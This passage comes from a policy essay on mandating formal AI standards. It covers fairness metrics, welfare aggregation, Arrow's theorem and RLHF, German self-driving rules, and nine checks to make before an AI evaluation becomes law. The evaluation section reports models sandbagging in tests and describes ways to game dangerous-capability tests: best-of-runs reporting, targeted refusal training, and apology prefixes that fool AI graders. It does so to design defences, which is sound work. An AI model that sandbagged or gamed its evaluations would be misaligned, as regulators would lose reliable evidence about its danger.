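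Allowing small differences is more promising. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research in which several criteria could be roughly met at once, especially by accurate models. In the example, a law that let error rates differ by up to five percentage points would accept the 95% tool and reject the 80% one, while a law that limited the ratio between the rates to two would reject both. Legislators would have to choose between these laws on grounds other than the mathematics.

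The purpose of a tool gives some guidance on which definition to require. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, a wrongful flag matters most when it puts someone in jail, while a missed case may matter more when a flag only leads to a second medical test. A definition written for one use is therefore easier to defend than one that covers all uses. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", which seems right, but a legislature can still choose a statistic for a particular purpose and defend the choice.

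### What a welfare rule must settle

A government might instead ask which option leaves people best off. Officials would estimate the welfare in each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results:

expected welfare = sum of (probability of an outcome × total welfare in that outcome).

Before regulators can make a formal definition of welfare compulsory, they have to specify whose welfare counts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks whether to include animals and people who are not yet born. Future people may greatly outnumber those alive now, so including them could change almost any result.

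The rule must also specify how to compare one person's welfare with another's. Suppose one policy gives Ann 6 units of welfare and Ben 2, while another gives Ann 3 and Ben 4. The first has the higher total, by 8 to 7. But if Ben's numbers only record his preferences, doubling them all changes none of his choices. The totals become 10 and 11, so the second policy now has the higher one.

Existing mandates use conventions to weigh one person's welfare against another's. The QALY counts a year of full health equally for everyone, but disabled people have objected to how it counts years in less than full health. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts a dollar equally for everyone, which gives more weight to the wishes of people who can afford to pay more.

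Risk also makes it hard to choose a formula. Suppose one policy gives a community 50 units of welfare for certain, and another gives it an even chance of 110 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, by 55 to 50, but many people would reject it. A rule that compared the expected square root of welfare would favour the safe policy, by 7.1 to 5.2. A defender of the simple sum could reasonably reply that the welfare figures should already reflect people's dislike of risk. But people differ in how cautious they are, so someone still has to decide how much caution to build in.

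A rule could also prioritise the worst-off instead of maximising total welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a way to build social objectives other than total welfare into AI systems, but agreeing on an objective is harder.

### Combining rankings

One way to avoid comparing people's welfare is to ask each person only to rank the options, then combine the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has limits. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions, which apply when there are at least three options:

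- The method works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the method ranks A above B.
- How it ranks A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all four conditions. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example of 23 voters.

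| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because this is a cycle, the method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

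The Borda count breaks Arrow's last condition. It ranks B above A here, but if C withdrew and nobody changed their mind, it would rank A above B.

Many methods of collective choice work tolerably well once we relax the last condition of Arrow's theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use comparable measures of how strongly people feel, although those methods bring back the problem of Ann and Ben. But a government that mandates one method cannot claim that the votes alone determined the result.

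AI developers already face this choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to score answers in line with their judgements. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training formula to a "hidden ballot box". *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the standard scoring method ranks answers as the Borda count would, so it would favour C in the example.

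The rule also depends on how developers collect the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training follows majority preferences if only one person judges each pair. It also cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of judges grows. A scoring model cannot represent a cycle, because scores always put answers in order.

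Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the method openly and to consult a representative group of the people the system affects, perhaps selected like a citizens' assembly. They also point out that a model could answer a controversial question by listing several views instead of choosing one.

### Visible trade-offs and fair procedures

Despite these problems, formal standards have a large advantage. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that people often can't explain their own decisions, or won't do so honestly. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with the applicant's sex changed, which is impossible with a manager's decision, and can also check what data the algorithm was trained on and what its designers set it to maximise.

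An algorithm can also show the trade-offs in each option. If a college wants to admit more students from poorly funded schools, it can estimate how far average first-year grades would fall and decide whether to accept that. Sometimes an algorithm can reduce a trade-off. In a study of bail decisions in New York, better predictions could in principle have let judges jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

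These benefits depend on rules that require organisations to keep training data and other records. The argument therefore supports compulsory record-keeping more directly than a compulsory definition of fairness, and someone still has to decide how to make the trade-off once it is visible.

Gabriel is mainly concerned with who chooses the principles, and how. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, he argues, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else through evidence and reason, so building it into powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He looks for principles that people could accept despite their differences. They might already share some, such as basic human rights. They might agree on others if nobody knew what position they would occupy in society. They could also choose principles by debating and voting.

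Gabriel acknowledges that each approach has difficulties. Rights against violence have wide support but don't settle most decisions, and the rights to goods and services that would give more guidance have less support. A review of 84 sets of AI principles found that they converged on ideas such as fairness and privacy but differed over what those ideas required. Voting raises Arrow's problem again, because people must first agree on how to vote.

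Gabriel's argument counts against experts or companies imposing a formula, but not against a formula that a legislature adopts after open debate and can later change. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. That is a good reason to make any such law easy to revise.

### Prohibitions instead of a formula

Germany tried to write ethical rules for self-driving cars without a formula. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) is the report of fourteen experts appointed by the transport minister, including lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed on 20 rules. In an unavoidable accident, a car must protect people ahead of animals and property. It must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it must not offset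 one victim against another.

Even the rule that people take priority over property has awkward cases. The commission recognised that property damage could cause an oil spill or cut off a city's electricity, and so might also hurt people. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most accidents.

The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count. It said that general programming to reduce injuries might be justifiable if it lowered everyone's risk equally. Suppose a car cannot stop, with five people ahead and one to the side. If none of the six knows in advance where they will be standing, each has a 5 in 6 chance of being hit if the car goes straight and a 1 in 6 chance if it swerves, so all of them have reason to want it to swerve. But someone who always keeps to the pavement would get no benefit from this rule and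 would bear extra risk, and the commission said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It suggested that the answer might differ when several people are already in immediate danger, but admitted that it had not reached full agreement. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, argued in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that counting victims is not enough, because a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of more than two million people, most respondents nevertheless wanted cars to save the larger group.

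The commission still required some measurement. It said that regulators should license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which requires comparing accident rates. Its prohibitions limited how a car could reduce harm.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. People who disagree about how to weigh lives can still agree on prohibitions like these, but prohibitions leave some choices open. The law does not specify whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five. The car's software will still do one or the other, so the manufacturer makes that choice.

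## What should be checked before an AI evaluation method is mandated?

Suppose a law lets a developer release an AI model only if the model completes fewer than 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected computer. A legislature that wanted to regulate a model's abilities directly might well write a rule like this. Developers would then want their models to score low on the test.

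Suppose also that a certain model would complete 25% of such tasks in the long run, so the rule is meant to stop it. If each task gives the model a separate 25% chance of success, its chance of completing 19 or fewer is

sum, for *k* from 0 to 19, of C(100, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(100 − *k*) ≈ 10%,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 100. A developer that runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score has a much better chance of passing, 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This assumes that the runs are independent. A model that always completed the same 25 tasks would score 25 every time.

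Luck is only one way to pass.

| What happens | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|
| One run, graded correctly | 10% |
| Lowest of ten runs | 65% |
| One run, but the grader misses a quarter of the completed tasks | 59% |
| One run, after training the model to refuse some of the test's tasks, so that it completes only 15% of them | 89% |

With both ten runs and the poor grader, the model would almost certainly pass, even though it is equally dangerous in every row. Nine checks would reveal or prevent most of these problems if they were made before the score has legal consequences.

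### 1. The score predicts harm outside the test

Banks' VaR figures looked sound in calm years and failed in the crisis, when they mattered most. A regulator therefore needs evidence that models with low scores do less harm once people use them.

AI researchers often don't provide such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks, or standard tests, from leading conferences. The review found that 53% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. It also found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review left out tests companies released without peer review, and a test designed for a law might be better. But legislators should not assume that a popular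 benchmark is valid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use.

A single score may also measure several things at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions were clearly better when they assumed separate tendencies to refuse direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text than when they assumed one general tendency to refuse.

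Under the invented rule, a model that completed 19 tasks all involving copyright and a model that completed 19 all involving biological weapons would both pass. Separate thresholds for each kind of harm would fix this, but they need more tasks. Suppose the 100 tasks were divided equally among five harms, and a model had to complete fewer than four of the 20 tasks for each harm to pass. A model with a true completion rate of 25% for one harm would still pass that part about 23% of the time.

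Even a precise measure of a model's ability does not measure its risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. The rule of 20 tasks is a capability threshold. A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Risk thresholds are closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably because there have been few incidents to learn from.

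*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, weighting failure rates by how common each harm is in real use. If a service handles ten million requests a day and one in 100 concerns medicines, a 1% failure rate on the medicine requests produces 1,000 failures a day. The same failure rate on a type of request that makes up one in 100,000 produces one failure a day. The regulator would still have to judge severity, since that single failure might do more harm than the 1,000 others combined.

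To pass this check, a regulator could record the scores of several released models and compare them with later misuse, near misses and small-scale harm. It could also run supervised trials in which people attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task with and without the model. This check is probably the slowest and most expensive, and it can never be complete for rare catastrophes.

### 2. Independent assessors get the same score

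When the Basel Committee gave banks identical portfolios, their capital figures differed threefold. AI safety tests can differ by even more.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five well-known safety benchmarks into their questions and their scorers, which are AI models with instructions for judging answers. They then used every scorer to judge 13 models' answers to every set of questions. For one set of questions, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four scorers rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe.

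The scorers disagreed largely because they defined "unsafe" differently. The one that gave 97% counted almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, while the one that gave 12% looked for specific harmful details. Either definition might suit some purpose, but a 20% threshold is meaningless until the law specifies which one to use.

The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever questions and scorer the researchers used. Models in the middle moved more, and one finance model's rank varied across nine of the 13 places. The benchmarks also agreed more on concrete harms, such as fraud, than on privacy, political campaigning or hate. These patterns are tentative because the researchers tested only 13 models, all open-source, but they suggest that a legislature should begin with harms that graders can recognise.

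For the invented rule, two teams could grade the same 100 answers without seeing each other's marks. A careful team would find about 25 completed tasks and the poor grader about 19, and they could compare marks to find which answers to re-examine. Correcting the marks would cut the model's chance of passing from 59% to 10%. Each team should also run the whole test itself, because differences in setup affect the results too.

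This check mainly takes assessors' time. If an expert needs an hour to grade each answer, a second opinion on a run of 100 answers takes 100 hours. Agreement doesn't prove that the assessors are right, since they may all follow the same bad instructions.

### 3. Paid teams have tried to beat the test

Regulators usually discovered a method's weaknesses after banks or companies had begun to use it. A regulator could pay people to look for weaknesses before mandating a method. It would give several teams a model and a few months, and offer a bonus for each way they find to lower the score without making the model safer.

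A team might train the model to refuse the published tasks and close variants. It might also exploit weaknesses in the grader. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's finding that adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted AI judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologised and then gave the dangerous instructions might therefore get a better mark.

The regulator can detect the first trick by adding fresh tasks that the team has never seen. In the last row of the table, the model completes 15% of the published tasks but would complete 25% of fresh ones. That ten-point gap could be luck with 100 tasks of each kind, but almost certainly not with 400. If the official test used only fresh tasks, the model's chance of passing would fall from 89% back to 10%.

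A method passes if the teams cannot move the score by more than a small margin, or if the regulator has closed each gap they found and a new team has failed to find another. Developers could still game a method that passes, because they will have more time and far more money at stake than the paid teams had. The exercise also produces a list of ways to cheat, which the regulator must keep secret until it has closed the gaps. These drawbacks seem minor compared with discovering the same tricks in use after release.

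### 4. A trial run without consequences

Before mandating an AI evaluation method, regulators could hold a trial run in which assessors calculate and publish the score but no AI model's release depends on it. JPMorgan skipped its usual trial of a new value-at-risk model in 2012.

A trial would show how long the test takes, how often assessors disagree and how many models score close to the threshold. Under the invented rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 20% passes about 46% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% fails about 11% of the time. If many models have true rates between 15% and 25%, chance will decide many cases, and the regulator should use more tasks before giving the result legal force.

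A trial with no sign of gaming is poor evidence that developers won't game the test once they have a reason to, since the German banks underestimated defaults only on loans where a low estimate saved them capital. But the trial gives the regulator a record of how models scored before developers had that reason. If scores later bunched at 18 and 19, the regulator could compare them with this record and use new tasks to check whether the models had really become safer.

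Checking a method first would delay the mandate, perhaps by one or two rounds of model releases. The regulator could shorten the delay by testing models already on sale instead of waiting for new ones.

### 5. The developer does not control the test

Banks calculated their own VaR, and companies could choose to publish only their best Chatbot Arena result. Koessler and colleagues expect the same problem with AI risk estimates, because companies could use the uncertainty in those estimates to get the answer they want "with an added veneer of plausibility".

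To pass this check, a method would need an independent assessor who chooses the tasks after the developer has submitted the final version of the model, sets the time limit and the tools, registers each run in advance and publishes every result. With one registered run, the model in the example passes 10% of the time instead of 65%. If the assessor averaged the scores from ten sets of fresh tasks, the model would pass less than 0.01% of the time.

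Averaging several runs reduces random error but doesn't correct bias. With the grader who misses a quarter of the completed tasks, the model's measured rate would be 18.75%, and averaging ten runs would raise its chance of passing from 59% to about 83%. The regulator therefore has to check the grading before it adds more runs.

The assessor also cannot assume that a low score shows the most a model can do. In experiments, models have sometimes done worse in a test than elsewhere, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sandbagging. In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is a pass. Assessors may need the developer's help to get the model's best performance, so the developer should take part but not decide which result counts.

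For risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate assessors separate parts of the problem. For a biological attack, the parts could be having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. This would make it hard for any assessor to aim for a particular total. But if all five were too optimistic and underestimated the probability of their step by a fifth, the product of their estimates would be about two-thirds too low.

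Independent testing requires early access to the model, strong security and skilled staff outside the companies. If developers choose and pay their assessors, the assessors have a reason to please them.

### 6. There is a second measure or a floor

The nuclear regulator does not accept a low estimate of risk as grounds for removing a safety barrier. A rule for AI could likewise require protection against theft, monitoring for misuse and a way to withdraw the model, whatever the model's evaluation score.

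A second measure helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If an AI judge marks the first set of tasks, adding another 100 tasks marked by the same judge would repeat its mistakes. A record of what users managed to do with an earlier version of the model could help because it doesn't rely on that judge.

A regulator can also set two thresholds, as many safety regulators do. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The invented rule could allow normal release below 10 tasks, release with extra safeguards from 10 to 19, and no release from 20. The model with a true rate of 25% would score below 20 about 10% of the time,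 but it would score below 10, and so be released without the extra safeguards, less than once in 10,000 runs.

Another possibility is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators and companies already use safety cases in healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars with machine-learning systems. An AI developer would have to explain why a model's test score, safeguards and monitoring plans together make release acceptable. A safety case can cover dangers that no test includes. But the developer writes it, and safety cases are much harder to compare than scores, so it can complement independent testing but not replace it.

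Each additional required test also blocks more harmless models. A model with a true rate of 15% fails one test about 11% of the time and at least one of two independent tests about 20% of the time.

### 7. The effects if every developer optimises for the same test

Similar risk models could drive the banks that used them to sell at the same time. Similarly, AI developers that train for the same test could end up with models that share a blind spot, and someone who found a way past one model's safeguards might get past the others' too.

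This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues explain that when many researchers work on one benchmark, they keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Test questions also end up in training data by accident. The reviewers discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models scored significantly higher than they did on similar new questions written by researchers.

A regulator can compare all developers' results on the official tasks with their results on secret ones. If the gap grows across the industry, the test is losing its value, even if no single company looks suspicious. The regulator should also measure what developers might sacrifice to score well. The easiest way to make a model complete fewer dangerous tasks is to have it refuse anything that sounds dangerous, including a nurse's question about an overdose.

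Writing new secret tasks every few months costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare. Keeping some old tasks in each version would make comparison easier. The Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators already recognise the general problem, and their April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to assess the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods.

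### 8. Who may change the method, and on what evidence

An Army officer changed one number in the Mississippi locks study, and successive presidents changed the official price of carbon severalfold. A law that mandates an AI evaluation should therefore specify who can change its tasks, grading and threshold.

The people who check an evaluation method need not be the people who set the threshold. Experts can decide whether a task is realistic or a grader is accurate, but the threshold depends on how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide this, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries, a difference too large for better data alone to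 remove.

A mandate should pass only if the law requires anyone who proposes changing the method to publish their reasons and score past models under both the old and the new version. Everyone could then see which verdicts would change, as they could when researchers recalculated 39 NICE decisions with new weights. This requirement slows corrections and gives lobbyists time to organise. For urgent repairs, such as replacing leaked tasks, the regulator could act first and publish its reasons afterwards.

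### 9. An expiry date and a replacement plan

VaR is still in force in the United States more than a decade after the Basel Committee proposed replacing it. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI tests become outdated much faster.

A test can stop being useful when scores are all high or all low. Stewart and colleagues found that three of four refusal datasets had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so those datasets could hardly distinguish between current models. Under the invented rule, the typical score might rise from 5 tasks to 60 within a year. The rule would then block nearly every new model, and the government would face heavy pressure to raise the threshold without much thought.

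The law could make the mandated test expire after two years, and require an earlier review if nearly all models passed or nearly all failed. The regulator would start trials of a replacement well before the expiry date. The law would also need to specify what happens if the replacement is late. The expiry date would achieve little if the old test continued, and developers would gain by delaying the replacement if the rule lapsed. A better default might be for the regulator to decide on each release individually until the new test was ready.

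This would create uncertainty for developers, because if a model took a year to build, the test might change before it was finished.

### How much the score should decide

Probably no current AI test would pass all nine checks, and VaR would have failed several when it became law. A regulator that required all nine for every use might never adopt a test, so the amount of checking should depend on what the score triggers. If developers only have to publish a score, independent testing and agreement between assessors may be enough, but a score that automatically blocks or allows a release needs much more checking.

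Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to carry out deeper tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. They would give risk thresholds more weight if risk estimates became more reliable.

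If a number is only advisory, people may ignore it. JPMorgan's managers repeatedly raised or disregarded their risk limits. A rule that makes a number advisory should therefore say who must respond to it, by when, and whether they must publish their reasons.

American bank regulators have moved towards flexibility. Their 2011 guidance asked banks to validate their models and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced it with guidance that keeps effective challenge but is not enforceable, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

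The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including these systems. Under the framework, controls may depend more on the consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

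Both documents contain useful ideas for an AI regulator, although they concern banks' use of models, not the release of new ones. They are weaker evidence that voluntary checking works, because JPMorgan adopted its faulty VaR model about nine months after the 2011 guidance came out.

### The objection from delay

The most serious objection to the nine checks is that AI may advance a long way while a regulator carries them out. The strength of this objection depends on what rules apply in the meantime. If developers can release anything they like until the test is ready, a year of checking could do more harm than a flawed rule.

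The regulator can reduce the delay by running most of the checks at the same time. During the trial run, paid teams can attack the test while assessors compare scores. Because the checks assess the method, the regulator need not repeat all of them for every model. Meanwhile, a law can require developers to report incidents, protect their models and give assessors access, none of which requires a validated score.

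A related objection is that without a mandated measure, developers decide for themselves what is safe. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept some level of risk each time they release a model, usually without stating it. A threshold set in advance makes it harder for companies to decide afterwards that whatever they found was acceptable. This is a good argument for setting a threshold early. It doesn't require the score to be the only criterion, because a regulator can also exercise judgement if it has the staff and legal power.

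Defenders of quick adoption also say that a government can improve an imperfect rule later. That argument is much stronger for a rule that already includes fresh tasks, published results and an expiry date. Regulators do sometimes improve rules, as when the Basel Committee added the output floor, but they are more likely to repair a flaw they can see. If a test passes dangerous models and nobody has yet misused them, it will look like a success, and companies that have learned to pass it will have a reason to defend it.

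### What can wait in an emergency

If a new kind of model made serious cyberattacks much easier, a government might want a release rule within weeks. The Federal Reserve guidance allows for similar urgency in banking. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but they can use it earlier if the need is urgent, as long as they tell those affected about its limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

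Some of the nine checks could follow adoption. Nobody can establish in a few weeks whether a score predicts harm, or how the whole industry will respond to the test. The trial run would have to happen while the rule was in force, although assessors could quickly score existing models as a baseline. Paid teams could spend a week or two looking for obvious ways to game the test and continue afterwards.

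The test should be under independent control from the start, because if developers can choose their own results, the government may learn almost nothing from the scores. Two teams should grade at least a sample of the same answers before the first decision. Basic safeguards should apply whatever the score. The law should set an early expiry date, perhaps six months away, and name who can change the method. These provisions take little time to write and would be harder to add once developers had planned around the rule.

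Until the missing checks were complete, a score of 20 or more could pause a release and send the case to a regulator for a decision within a fixed time. The regulator could still stop a model with a lower score if there was other evidence of danger.
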